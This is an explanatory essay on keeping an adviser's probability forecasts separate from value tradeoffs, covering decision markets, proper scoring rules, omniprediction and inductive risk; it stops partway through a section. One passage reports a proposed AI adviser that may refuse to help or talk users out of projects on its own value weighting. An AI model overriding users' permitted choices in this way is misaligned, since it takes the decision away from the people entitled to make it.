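# Separating factual forecasts from value tradeoffs in AI advice on decisions

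## How a decision divides into forecasts and values

Separating forecasts from values splits a decision between two parties. One party states which outcomes matter to it and how much. The other predicts what each available option would bring about. The economist Robin Hanson gave the approach its best-known form in futarchy, a system of government in which elected representatives would define the goals and betting markets would pick the policies. More recently, people have proposed AI systems that do the predicting. The attraction in both cases is that predictions, unlike statements about what matters, can eventually be checked against events. People or machines that make many predictions therefore build up a track record, which a decision-maker can use to judge how far to trust them.

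### A lab decides whether to release a model

Suppose an AI lab has finished training a model and asks an adviser whether to release it now or delay for three months. Releasing now would bring 10 units of benefit, and delaying would bring 7. The adviser forecasts a 4% chance of a serious misuse incident if the lab releases now and a 1% chance if it delays. An incident cancels out w units of benefit. The number w is a value weight, which measures how much one outcome (an incident) matters relative to another (a unit of benefit). All of these figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

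The expected value of an option is the average of its possible results, with each result counted in proportion to its probability. If the lab releases now, it has a 96% chance of getting the full 10 units and a 4% chance of getting 10 − w. So:

EV(release) = 0.96 × 10 + 0.04 × (10 − w) = 10 − 0.04w

EV(delay) = 0.99 × 7 + 0.01 × (7 − w) = 7 − 0.01w

Delaying gives up 3 units of benefit and lowers the risk by 3 percentage points. The two options are equal when 3 = 0.03w, so the break-even weight is w = 100. The lab should release if w is below 100 and wait if it is above 100.

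| Cost of an incident (w) | Release now | Delay three months | Better option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 8 | 6.5 | Release |
| 100 | 6 | 6 | Equal |
| 200 | 2 | 5 | Delay |

Two members of the lab's board could both accept the 4% and the 1% and still vote differently, if one thinks an incident would be as bad as losing 50 units of benefit and the other thinks it would be as bad as losing 200. Further research on misuse rates wouldn't resolve their disagreement, because they already agree on the facts.

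Members can also disagree because their forecasts differ. Suppose both put w at 120, but one puts the chance of an incident after a delay at 1% and the other, who doubts that three months of extra work would achieve much, puts it at 2%. For the doubtful member, delay lowers the risk by only 2 percentage points for the same loss of 3 units, so the break-even weight rises to 150 and release scores higher (5.2 against 4.6). The other member prefers delay (5.8 against 5.2). Evidence could end this dispute, but a board that hears only "release" and "delay" from its members can't tell whether they disagree about forecasts or values.

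The general formula for an option a is

EV(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) × V(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, and V(o) is the value of each. The term P(o | do(a)) is a causal forecast: the probability of outcome o if somebody carried out option a. The "do" is there because learning that a lab chose to release also tells a forecaster something about the lab, which is a different matter from what the release itself would cause. Weighing is the work that the V terms do, trading outcomes off against each other to reach a choice.

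If the lab accepts these forecasts and releases, it has acted as though w were below 100, whether or not anyone said so. Some people dislike writing down a number like w because it seems to treat harm as something that can be traded for benefits, but leaving it out doesn't avoid the judgment. Wu and Dworkin (2023), in *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding*, make a similar point about research grants. They start from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, by which anyone with consistent preferences over gambles chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. A funder therefore has such a function, but the usual frameworks for reviewing proposals leave it implicit.

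The benefit figures in the example have a smaller version of the same problem. The figure of "10 units" combines a forecast of how many people would use the model, and for what, with a judgment of what that use is worth. A careful adviser would separate the forecast from the judgment here too.

### Scoring the forecasts

To resolve a forecast is to settle it by observing what happened. If the lab releases the model and everyone has agreed on what counts as a serious incident and over what period, then the 4% forecast will resolve one way or the other. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, uses forecasting in this way in its own work: its staff often attach predictions to the grants they approve, and the organisation credits the psychologist Philip Tetlock with showing that selecting good forecasters, training them and combining their estimates makes forecasts more accurate. (Predictions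 about a grant that the staff turned down would be harder to score, because an untaken option never produces the result that would resolve them.)

The most common score is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecast of a 4% chance of an incident scores 0.04² = 0.0016 if no incident follows and 0.96² = 0.9216 if one does. A single score is very weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, since an event correctly given a 4% chance still happens now and then. The average over many forecasts is the meaningful measure.

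The squaring may look arbitrary, but it has a purpose. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is 4% and wonders whether to report something else. The expected scores are:

- report 4%: 0.04 × 0.9216 + 0.96 × 0.0016 = 0.0384
- report 1%: 0.04 × 0.9801 + 0.96 × 0.0001 = 0.0393
- report 10%: 0.04 × 0.81 + 0.96 × 0.01 = 0.0420

Honesty gives the lowest expected score. A forecaster who believes p and reports r expects a score of p(1 − p) + (r − p)², and the second term is zero only when r equals p. A formula with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Many natural-looking formulas lack it. If the lab scored its adviser on the gap between forecast and outcome without squaring it, the honest forecast of 4% would have an expected score of 0.0768 and a forecast of 0% would have one of 0.04, so the adviser would expect a better score for reporting that incidents never happen.

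Calibration is a separate test. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred releases a 4% risk of an incident, about four should have one. Calibration is useful, but a calibrated forecaster can still be no help at all. Suppose half of all releases carry a 7% risk and half carry 1%, and a forecaster says 4% every time. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated over the whole set but never distinguishes a dangerous release from a safe one. On the Brier score, where lower is better, this forecaster averages 0.0384, and one who tells the two groups apart averages 0.0375. The gap is small because incidents are rare, so detecting it takes many resolved forecasts.

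The same procedure can't score w. If the lab releases the model and an incident happens, neither the board member who said 50 nor the one who said 200 gets a bad score, because there is no outcome for w to put into the formula. The incident may have cost money or harmed people, and forecasts of how much money or how many people resolve in the ordinary way, but how much to care about those outcomes is still open.

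Regret is a harder case. The member who said 50 might be horrified afterwards and say that 200 was right all along. A forecaster could have predicted that reaction and scored well for it. But treating the later view as correct and the earlier one as a mistake is itself a value judgment, and waiting longer won't resolve it.

So an adviser could have an excellent Brier score and still give the lab bad advice by weighing incidents in a way the lab would reject. The lab can use its own w if the adviser reports "4% and 1%". Given only "delay", a lab whose w is 50 cannot tell that it should ignore the advice.

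### Decision markets and the CEO

Hanson invented decision markets as a graduate student at the California Institute of Technology. His *My Best Idea* (2026) describes them as a combination of two old ideas. One is that speculative markets are good at pooling scattered information, because anyone who knows that a price is wrong can make money by correcting it. The other is that information is valuable mainly when it informs a particular decision. He had been writing about betting markets since around 1988, mostly with topics of public debate in mind. Combining the two ideas suggested that the most useful bets would be about the consequences of specific choices.

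Hanson applied this to company bosses in *Markets for Telling CEOs to Step Down* (April 1996). Boards are supposed to oversee the chief executive, but the chief executive often nominates the board members. Hanson observed that a company's value often jumps when an unaccountable CEO dies, and he wanted a market from which shareholders could learn, while the CEO was still alive, whether the company would be worth more under someone else. He followed this with an article on decision markets in 1999. He may not have been the first to think of running a company on bets. His *Hail Jeffrey Wernick* relays an entrepreneur's claim that he managed two firms with internal prediction markets for some 15 to 20 years from 1981, and that one of them used the markets even to decide hiring.

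An ordinary betting price can be read as a forecast. In the Cato Institute's *Prediction Markets, with Robin Hanson*, Hanson describes an asset that pays $10 if inflation comes in below some target. If people will buy it at $3.20 and sell it at $3.30, the prices imply a chance of about 32 or 33%. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher has a reason to buy, and buying pushes the price up.

In a conditional market, the exchange also cancels every trade and refunds everyone if a stated condition fails. Hanson's *If I Had A Million* describes the CEO version, with two such markets for each company. The example below uses invented prices to show how it would work.

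An exchange opens two markets in a company's shares until the end of the quarter. Trades in the "dump" market stand only if the CEO leaves by then, and trades in the "keep" market stand only if the CEO stays. A trader who thinks the shares would be worth $115 under a new CEO sees them at $108 in the dump market and buys one. Others buy too, and the dump price settles at $110 while the keep price stays at $100. The board sees the $10 gap and fires the CEO. The dump trades now go through, so the trader pays $108 for the share and makes money if it is worth more. The exchange cancels the keep trades and returns all the cash and shares. No one will find out whether $100 was a good estimate of the company's value under the old CEO.

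The refund is what makes the price conditional. Write C for the event that the CEO leaves and S for the later value of a share. A trader who buys at price x in the dump market expects to gain

P(C) × (E[S | C] − x) + (1 − P(C)) × 0

where E[S | C] is the expected share value given that the CEO leaves. The zero is the refund. The whole expression is positive exactly when x is below E[S | C], however likely or unlikely the departure is. So a trader who is fairly sure that the CEO will survive can still bid honestly on what would happen otherwise, and the price is a decision-conditional forecast, an estimate of the outcome given that the board chooses a particular option. There is a catch in the P(C) at the front, though. If the chance of a firing is 2%, our trader's $7 advantage has an expected worth of 14 cents, which doesn't pay for much research.

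The 1996 proposal had only the dump market, and Hanson suggested comparing its price with the ordinary share price. This comparison understates the effect of the CEO leaving, because the ordinary price already averages over both possibilities. If q is the chance that the CEO leaves, the ordinary price should equal q × (dump price) + (1 − q) × (keep price). With the prices above and q at 20%, the ordinary price is $102, which is $8 below the dump price. With q at 90%, the ordinary price is $109 and the gap is only $1, even though the CEO is just as bad for the company. Comparing the dump price with the price in a separate keep market avoids this problem. In the later design Hanson also added a third market, on the chance of departure, so that the exchange could keep all the prices consistent with the ordinary one.

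A decision market consists of a conditional market for each option and a rule that turns the markets' prices into a choice. Without the rule, the prices are only advice. Hanson (2000), in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, writes such a rule for an imaginary company, OldTek. The board must fire the CEO if the dump price is "clearly higher" than the keep price, which could mean that the best offer to buy in the dump market exceeds the best offer to sell in the keep market for 90% of the last week of the quarter. Junior employees could trade anonymously, so that someone who knows the CEO is incompetent could profit without losing their job. The CEO could trade only under his own name, so that other traders could see if he was trading to protect his position and discount for it.

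### From companies to governments

The same paper scales the mechanism up to a country, a proposal called futarchy. Elected representatives define the outcome measure used to compare policies and later oversee its measurement. Hanson calls his measure "GDP+", meaning national income plus whatever else the representatives decide to count, such as leisure, lifespan or the state of the environment. Traders buy and sell assets that pay in proportion to the measured figure, in one market for the case where a proposed policy N passes and another for the case where the status quo Q continues. The policy becomes law if market prices clearly imply that E[W | N] is higher than E[W | Q], where W is measured welfare.

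Hanson's slogan for this is "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". He said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that democracy currently combines people's values and their information. He thinks it combines the information badly, but he would leave the voting on values alone. In his short manifesto *Futarchy*, Hanson says the design doesn't favour any particular politics. It could produce extreme socialism or a minimal state, depending on what voters ask for and what traders think would deliver it.

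Hanson's case for futarchy rests on three assumptions: democracies fail largely because they don't gather enough of the available information, speculative markets are the best institutions known for gathering it, and it is possible to tell after the fact whether a nation is rich and happy or poor and miserable. He also argues that economists who would recommend a policy because a statistical study suggests it raises GDP, as many would, should trust the market price at least as much as the study. His reasoning is that a convincing study should convince traders too, and that traders who disagree with it probably have good reasons. This is a decent argument that traders read evidence well, but it assumes that the study and the price measure the same thing. A conditional price can reflect why a government adopted a policy as well as what the policy does.

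He claims only that futarchy deserves a prototype, which people who argue over it tend to miss. He presents the idea as an engineer would, who will happily work on something with a 5% chance of success if success would pay thirty times the cost, and he spends much of the paper on thirty-three possible objections.

Markets close to the conditional half of the design already existed. Hanson points to the Iowa Electronic Markets, small real-money election markets whose 1996 prices could be combined to estimate how each possible Republican nominee would do against Bill Clinton. At every point, some other candidate had a higher expected vote share than Bob Dole, who won the nomination. The party had no rule tying its choice to these prices.

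The CEO markets never opened. In *If I Had A Million*, Hanson budgeted a million dollars for markets on every Fortune 500 company. Half was for legal and administrative costs, and half was for subsidies to attract traders, or $1,000 per company. Regulation was one obstacle, but Hanson told Hanania in the interview *Futarchy* that the bigger one was finding boards that wanted to see the numbers.

### An AI in place of the traders

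Attracting traders costs money, and most decisions are too small or too obscure to attract any. If an AI system can forecast about as well as a good human forecaster, this obstacle mostly goes away. A decision-maker describes the options and the goal, and the model estimates how likely each option is to achieve it.

Supporters of what they call "artificial wisdom", AI that helps people avoid large mistakes in planning, have proposed decision forecasting systems along these lines. People would keep control of the goals, and the AI would work out which course of action serves those goals and show its reasoning. Supporters argue that such a system could serve an individual or a charity as easily as a government, and that small organisations should try it first. They also worry that an AI agent with bad goals could use the same forecasts to pursue those goals.

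The proposed system would also watch for tiny probabilities of catastrophe. Suppose it estimates that one person's project adds 0.1% to the chance of human extinction, and that a thousand people are likely to take similar risks. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them ends in disaster is about 63%, so the small number is worth reporting. But the proposal also allows the system to refuse to help, or to talk the user out of the project. Doing either means acting on a value weight for extinction, which no forecasting score covers. I suspect few people would want to give up that safeguard just to keep forecasts and values separate.

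FutureSearch turned the idea into a product in 2026. According to its *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, the user supplies an outcome and a list of options, and the company's instructions tell the model to imagine itself in the room with the person deciding, treat each option as a separate hypothetical, and count other people's reactions among the effects. This wording is meant to elicit a causal forecast, because the answer to a plain conditional question can reflect how the choice came about. One application, *using forecasts to inform donation decisions* (2026), covers 18 funding proposals in AI safety, with forecasts for giving none, part or all of the money. The exercise left out proposals that didn't suit the chosen outcome, such as projects to raise public awareness.

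FutureSearch's *Dump the CEO, Thirty Years Later* also puts Hanson's original question to an AI forecaster, asking how eight large companies would do if they kept their CEO for now or replaced them. A run took about twenty minutes and cost about $30. The median forecast of 2029 earnings per share was lower under replacement for all eight companies, though the gaps were small compared with the uncertainty. A second run gave similar gaps. FutureSearch takes this as a reason to trust the forecasts, but it is a weak one, since a system can make the same mistake twice. The outcomes won't be known until 2029. A trader with a bad estimate loses money in the meantime, but an AI forecaster doesn't, so it has to be judged by its scores on questions that have already resolved.

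How much FutureSearch's Tesla forecasts differed between keeping and replacing Elon Musk depended heavily on the outcome it asked about. The median forecast for earnings per share was $2.35 if the board kept him and $2.33 if it replaced him. For the share price, the medians were $430 and $320. These forecasts would give a board that cared about the share price a strong reason to keep him, but they would give a board that cared about earnings almost no reason to prefer either option.

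## When forecasts can be kept apart from values, and when they cannot

An adviser that only forecasts is useful if people who care about different things can all use the same forecasts. Philosophers of science argued in the 1950s about whether an expert could supply such forecasts, and computer scientists have since proved theorems about when an imperfect forecaster can. Only some decisions meet the conditions, so a builder should check whether a decision does before building an adviser for it.

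### One probability for the physician and the vet

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't keep ethics out of their work because it includes accepting and rejecting hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist must decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should require stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

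Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that if accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgment, scientists should stop accepting hypotheses and report probabilities instead. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that might contain active virus. A physician is deciding whether to give it to a child, and a vet is deciding whether to give it to a pet monkey. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe makes both decisions at once, and may well get one of them wrong. Applying the strictest standard doesn't help, because it would be too strict for the vet.

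Suppose, with invented numbers, that using a clean batch gains 10 units for either patient, using a contaminated one loses 990 units for the child and 90 for the monkey, and leaving the batch on the shelf gains nothing. If p is the chance of contamination, the physician expects 10(1 − p) − 990p from using the batch, which is positive only when p is below 1%. The vet expects 10(1 − p) − 90p, which is positive when p is below 10%. Both can act on a scientist's estimate of 2%, with the physician refusing the batch and the vet using it. The scientist doesn't need to know the size of either loss to make that estimate, and it will still be useful if somebody finds a third use for the vaccine.

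Jeffrey admitted that his view had serious difficulties. It needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence confers probability on a hypothesis. It also looked nothing like ordinary science, since books on electrodynamics list Maxwell's equations without giving their probabilities. Scoring forecasts avoids part of the first difficulty, because a user can check a forecaster's calibration without settling what justified each number.

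### What an imperfect forecaster can guarantee

If the scientist's probabilities are exactly right, every user can pick their own best action from them. But real forecasters make mistakes, and a mistake that doesn't matter to the vet could matter a great deal to the physician.

Training can make this worse. Developers usually train a machine-learning system to minimise one loss function, a formula for how bad each action is given what happens, and the system may lose information needed to minimise other losses. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a quantity that is zero with 40% probability and otherwise equally likely to be anywhere between 0.8 and 1. The best single guess under squared error is the mean, 0.54 (the paper prints 0.45, apparently a slip). Under absolute error it is the median, about 0.83. Someone who has only one of these numbers can't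 work out the other.

An omnipredictor is a predictor that avoids this problem. Let L be a family of loss functions and C a set of rival rules, each of which picks an action directly from the facts of a case. A predictor f is an (L, C, δ)-omnipredictor if for every loss ℓ in L there is a function k such that

E[ℓ(y, k(f(x)))] ≤ min over c in C of E[ℓ(y, c(x))] + δ

Here x stands for the facts of the case, y for what happened and δ for a small error. The function k turns a forecast into an action, like the physician's "refuse if the risk is above 1%", and uses only the forecast. So a user with a new loss function needs no data or retraining. By acting on the forecasts, they do almost as well as they would with the best rule in C for their loss.

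Gopalan and colleagues get this guarantee from multicalibration, a stricter condition related to calibration. Cases that receive the same forecast form a group, and the predictor is multicalibrated if no rule in C correlates much with the outcome y within these groups. More exactly, for every c in C, the absolute covariance between c(x) and y within each group, averaged over the groups, is at most a small number α.

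Suppose half of all vaccine batches come from an old production line and have a 3.5% risk of contamination, while the other half come from a new line and have a 0.5% risk. A forecaster who says 2% every time is calibrated. But the rule "refuse batches from the old line" has a covariance with contamination of 0.5 × 0.035 − 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.0075. If C contains that rule, α must be at least 0.0075.

The proof works through one group at a time. It assumes that the loss is convex, meaning that the average of two actions never has a larger loss than the average of their losses. A rule in C may prescribe many different actions within the group. Because the loss is convex, we can replace these actions with two averages, one over the cases where the event happened and one over the cases where it didn't, without raising the rule's loss. Multicalibration makes the two averages nearly equal, so the rule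 does hardly any better than a single fixed action for the whole group. The best fixed action is the one that a user would choose by assuming the forecast is correct.

The error δ is 2αB + ε, where B is the steepest rate at which the loss changes with the action and ε is an allowance that is zero for most common losses. With α at 0.0075, the physician (B = 990) could lose up to 14.85 units per batch compared with the best rule in C, and the vet (B = 90) up to 1.35. In the example, the physician actually loses only 2.5 units per batch on average, because she refuses new-line batches she should have used, and the vet loses nothing. The bound is loose, but it correctly implies that forecasts good enough for a low-stakes user may not be good enough for a high-stakes one.

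The theorem has other limits. Gopalan and colleagues show that multicalibration doesn't give the same guarantee for losses that aren't convex, or against rules that apply a cut-off to the functions in C. The error bound for a subgroup of cases grows as the subgroup gets rarer. The theorem also doesn't cover rules outside C, so a predictor can meet the theorem's conditions and still miss a danger sign that no rule in C uses.

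For an adviser, the theorem's most important limit is its assumption that y doesn't depend on the action. The assumption holds for the physician, whose decision about a batch doesn't change whether it is contaminated. It fails for a lab deciding whether to release its model, because the release affects the chance of a misuse incident. The lab therefore needs a separate forecast for each option, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to get these forecasts.

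### Knowing your losses in advance

*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) starts with a hospital that buys forecasts from an outside supplier. The predictor uses a photograph of a skin lesion to assign probabilities to seven conditions. The hospital would like full calibration, meaning that among patients who receive the same list of seven probabilities, the conditions occur in those proportions. But the number of possible lists can grow exponentially with the number of conditions, and no supplier has enough data to check them all.

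Decision calibration asks for less. It requires that, for every loss ℓ in a chosen family and every decision rule d in a chosen set,

E[ℓ(Ŷ, d(p̂(X)))] = E[ℓ(Y, d(p̂(X)))]

The left side is the loss the hospital would calculate by assuming that the conditions Ŷ follow the forecasts p̂(X), and the right side is the loss it suffers given the true conditions Y. If the two sides are equal throughout the family of losses, the hospital knows its average loss in advance and can't reduce it by switching to a decision rule designed for another loss in the family.

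Ignoring forecasting errors that don't affect decisions reduces the amount of data needed. For users who choose among at most K actions, the number of examples needed grows only polynomially in K and the number of conditions. Zhao and colleagues' algorithm looks for the division of forecasts among the K actions that gives the largest average errors, corrects the forecasts assigned to each action by the average error for that action, and repeats.

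One test used a public set of skin-lesion images and a classifier that was right about 90% of the time. For a hospital deciding whether to treat, the true loss was generally much greater than the forecasts implied, but after recalibration the two losses almost matched. Across 500 randomly generated loss functions with three actions, recalibration reduced both the average and the worst gap between true and forecast loss in about five steps, and accuracy rose slightly. The benefit was smaller on a set of everyday images with 1,000 classes. These results are good evidence that one set of forecasts can serve many users, although random loss functions may not resemble those of real hospitals.

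Like ordinary calibration, decision calibration doesn't make forecasts informative. A predictor that gives every patient the same average rates satisfies it perfectly. The guarantee applies only to averages, and Zhao and colleagues warn that a hospital can't use it to promise any individual patient a low expected loss. Such a guarantee may suit a hospital with thousands of patients, but it is much less useful to a government deciding once whether to build a reactor.

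Recent omniprediction methods need less data and apply more generally. Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, prove that multicalibration is strictly harder to achieve than omniprediction, so methods that rely on multicalibration use more data than necessary. Their algorithm works directly on proper losses, a family that includes the Brier score.

*Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026) also weakens the convexity requirement. Its algorithms make forecasts one after another and handle any finite list of bounded losses. Their total excess loss over T forecasts grows roughly as the square root of T, so the average excess shrinks towards zero.

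Forecasting more than two outcomes still requires a lot of data. *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (2026) cites an earlier general method whose data requirement grows roughly as ε^(−4k−2), where k is the number of outcome classes and ε is the permitted error. The best methods for two outcomes need about ε^(−2). At an error of 0.1, this factor is 10^14 for three classes, compared with 100 for two. These are worst-case guarantees, and a particular problem may need far less data.

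### Deciding how hard to look

Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's proposal. He argued that reporting a probability of 2% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 2%, which requires a value judgment. Jeffrey replied that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, though he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view.

Jeffrey's reply works fairly well for a forecaster under a proper scoring rule. A forecaster torn between 1% and 3% doesn't have to decide which is true, because the report with the best expected score is an average of the two, weighted by how plausible each is.

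Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, revived the objection by looking at what scientists do before they report anything. Inductive risk is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, and she argues that scientists run it whenever they choose a method, classify data or pick a model. Her main example is a 1978 study by Dow Chemical toxicologists, who fed dioxin to rats for two years. Pathologists have read the rats' liver slides at least three times (for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and for the paper industry in 1990) and counted different numbers of tumours each time. The seven pathologists in 1990 couldn't agree, so they took majority votes.

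A pathologist risks needless regulation by calling every borderline slide cancerous, and risks people's health by calling them all benign. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would normally help, but at the higher doses visible liver damage revealed the dose, and most of the borderline slides came from those livers. After the 1990 reading, Maine relaxed its dioxin rules.

The choice of model mattered even more. Some scientists assume that dioxin causes no cancer below a certain dose, and others assume that the risk falls steadily with the dose but never reaches zero. With 50 female rats at each dose, the study was too small to detect a one-percentage-point rise in cancer, so it couldn't settle the question. Countries that assumed a safe dose have set limits about a hundred times higher than those in countries, such as the United States, that didn't. Douglas would let values determine which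 risks of error are acceptable, but never count them as evidence.

One answer is to apply Jeffrey's method earlier. A pathologist could call a slide 60% likely to be cancerous, and a modeller could average the two dose models, weighted by their probabilities. MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, defends value-neutral risk assessment. He objects that the argument from inductive risk treats risk assessment as a series of hypothesis tests, which he considers a poor model of it. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, concede that his criticism works against some versions of the argument, but maintain that research still involves trade-offs that no formal method or general rule can resolve.

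Hicks and colleagues are right about at least one trade-off, which is when to stop gathering evidence. Using more rats would reduce both kinds of error, but according to Douglas a two-year study with only 200 rats cost about $3 million. No one can decide from probabilities alone whether the extra accuracy is worth the money.

An AI forecaster that searches for its own evidence must decide on every question whether to keep searching. Suppose it has reached 2% for a vaccine batch, and one more search would reveal which production line the batch came from. The search is worth nothing to the vet, who would use the batch at 0.5% or at 3.5%, but it is worth 2.5 units to the physician. Half the time it would show that the batch came from the new line, and she could then use it for an expected gain of 0.995 × 10 − 0.005 × 990 = 5. The right place to stop therefore depends on the users' values, and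 a designer who fixes a stopping rule without asking about them has to guess what is at stake for each user.

Scoring the forecasts doesn't correct a bad guess. Learning the production line improves the expected Brier score by 0.015² = 0.000225. On another question, a search that is equally likely to move a 50% forecast to 40% or 60% improves the expected score by 0.1² = 0.01, about 44 times as much. Developers who train a system to get the best average score from a limited number of searches will teach it to neglect searches about the vaccine.

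What the forecaster searches for also affects the forecast. Suppose it finds records of 200 similar batches, of which 2 were contaminated and 4 had disputed test results. The base rate is 1% if it counts the disputed batches as clean, 3% if it counts them as contaminated, and 2% if it gives each an even chance of being contaminated. The even chance is a probability judgment, and if it is fair, it doesn't depend on values. But a forecaster that searches only for reports of contamination will find a biased set of records, and a user who sees only the final number can't detect the bias.

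So inductive risk only partly prevents forecasts from being separated from values. Values should not change the number a forecaster reports from given evidence, but they should affect how much evidence it collects. A builder can let the user set the search budget. Better still, the forecaster can report how much more searching might change the forecast: "2%, and another search would probably move this to 0.5% or 3.5%." The physician would then ask for the search, but the vet wouldn't.

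Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics who faulted Rudner's argument but thinks science advisers must make value judgments anyway, for pragmatic reasons that include the form in which they have to communicate. An AI adviser can avoid some of these judgments by reporting its numbers. If it reports a 2% risk only as "low risk", it has used the vet's standard, and the physician may never find out.

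### Why choices don't reveal beliefs

Separating beliefs from values is much harder if all the evidence comes from someone's choices. Suppose a hospital manager will pay up to 2 units for insurance against a contaminated batch. She may think there is a 20% chance of losing 10 units, or a 40% chance of losing 5. The expected loss is 2 units in both cases, so her choice doesn't show which she believes.

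Watching her make more choices of this kind won't settle it. Suppose she ranks options by the sum of P(s) × U(s, o) over the possible states of the world s, where P is her probabilities, U is her values, and o is what the option gives her in that state. For any other probabilities Q that are positive for the same states, we can define new values V(s, o) = U(s, o) × P(s)/Q(s). Each term Q × V equals P × U, so someone with beliefs Q and values V would make the same choices.

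Decision theorists call this the problem of state-dependent utility. Several standard theories avoid it by assuming that some prizes are worth the same in every state. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane pointed out in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) that the supposedly unique probability that results depends on which prizes the theorist treats as constant in value.

For example, suppose two states are equally likely. A euro is worth a dollar in the first and 50 cents in the second, and a person values dollars equally in both. If bets pay in dollars, she treats the states as equally likely. If they pay in euros, she will swap one ticket that pays a euro in the first state for two that each pay a euro in the second, as if she believed the first state had a probability of two-thirds. *The Effect of Exchange Rates on Statistical Decisions* (2011), by the same three statisticians, examines how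 the units in which people pay losses affect the ranking of decisions.

Market prices have this weakness. A trader who would lose her job in a recession values a dollar more then, so she will pay extra for a bet that pays off if one happens. If many traders are in her position, the price will overstate the chance of a recession.

Forecasts are much easier to separate from values when an adviser states its probabilities, because nobody has to infer them from a choice. People can then check the probabilities against outcomes. If events that the adviser gives a 40% chance happen 20% of the time, the 40% was wrong, whatever anyone's values are.

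This works only if enough forecasts resolve, and the scoring itself can bring the problem back. Suppose a forecaster who believes p cares m times as much about the Brier penalty when the event happens as when it doesn't. The best report for that forecaster is

r = pm / (pm + 1 − p)

With p at 20% and m at 2⅔, r is 40%. Developers could create this bias by accident if they punished an AI more heavily for missing a disaster than for raising a false alarm. A long record of resolved forecasts would expose it, but rare disasters may not have such a record.

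Schervish and colleagues prove that a person's choices can reveal a unique state-dependent utility if some of the options are hypothetical ones in which an auxiliary experiment determines both the prize and the state. For example, someone asking the manager about her values could tell her to imagine that a lottery with known odds decides whether the batch is contaminated. Her answers then can't reflect her own estimate of the odds.

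### A mild incident and a severe one

People can apply their values only to the outcomes that a forecast distinguishes. Suppose option X has a 4% chance of an incident that would cause a loss of 20 units, and option Y has a 1% chance of one that would cause a loss of 1,000. An adviser asked for the chance of any incident would report 4% for X and 1% for Y, which makes Y look safer. But the expected loss is 0.04 × 20 = 0.8 for X and 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 for Y. Y's expected loss is 12.5 times as large, even though both forecasts are correct.

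Neither omniprediction nor decision calibration protects the user here. In both, the loss depends only on the action and the outcome label, which here is "incident" or "no incident". A user who already knew how much damage an incident would do under each action could enter a loss of 20 for an incident under X and 1,000 for one under Y, and would then choose correctly. But the amount of damage is mostly a factual question, so the user would be making a forecast that the forecaster should have supplied, and nobody would score it.

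The remedy is to split the label by severity. If the adviser reports a 4% chance of a minor incident under X and a 1% chance of a severe one under Y, X is the better choice for a user who considers a severe incident more than four times as bad as a minor one. In the example, it is fifty times as bad. Users who disagree about that ratio can still use the same forecasts.

However, finer labels are harder to check because each one covers fewer incidents. A builder has to stop dividing labels at some point, and should prioritize distinctions that could change a user's choice.

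Some objections to an option don't concern uncertain outcomes. A lab's board might refuse to release a model because it promised a regulator it would wait. The board doesn't need a probability to know that a release would break the promise. It can rule out the release before anyone makes a forecast, or weigh the broken promise against the benefits of release, but an adviser that compares only incident rates will miss this objection.

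### How US regulators drew the line

American regulators have tried this kind of separation on a large scale. In 1983 the US National Research Council, which advises the federal government, published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*. The report distinguished risk assessment, the scientific estimate of how much harm a hazard does, from risk management, the choice of what to do about it. It advised agencies to keep the two conceptually distinct but didn't recommend moving them into separate organisations. It also acknowledged that assessors have to choose between plausible assumptions when the evidence is inconclusive, as the dioxin researchers did, and recommended that agencies follow uniform written guidelines for those choices.

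The Council revised this approach in 1996 with *Understanding Risk*. An assessment can be technically sound but useless if it answers a question the affected people weren't asking. The new report recommended involving those people from the start, when analysts decide which harms to study, and alternating between analysis and discussion as results come in. Scientists would still produce the estimates. Douglas went further in her 1998 dissertation, *The Use of Science in Policy-Making*, concluding that risk assessment can't be considered free of values and that the regulatory process has to change to accommodate those values.

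The builder of an AI adviser could borrow from both reports. Users can help choose the outcomes before forecasting starts, and the builder can write down in advance how to treat disputed records and competing models, so that nobody chooses the method after seeing which option it favours.

### A test for builders

A builder can try out a proposed split on a few sample decisions:

1. List the results that any intended user would want to tell apart. If two of them share a label and the difference could change a choice, divide the label.
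2. Give the draft forecasts to two people with opposite priorities. If either of them has to guess at a further fact before choosing, add a forecast of that fact.
3. Run the forecaster repeatedly on the same evidence, telling it in half of the runs that the user dreads an incident and in the other half that the user hardly minds. If the probabilities differ by more than they do between ordinary repeat runs, values are leaking into the forecasts.
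4. Double the search budget. If the new probabilities would change some user's choice, let that user decide how long the forecaster should search.
5. Count how many similar forecasts have already resolved. If there are only a handful, tell users that nobody has yet been able to check the probabilities.

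## Choosing the outcome measure and the weights

Once a decision passes those checks, someone has to choose which outcomes the forecasts will cover and how much each one counts. Hanson calls this voting on values, but people need something definite to vote on. They must decide whether to combine the outcomes into one number, how far ahead to look, whose lives to include, and who may change the measure later.

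### One number or several

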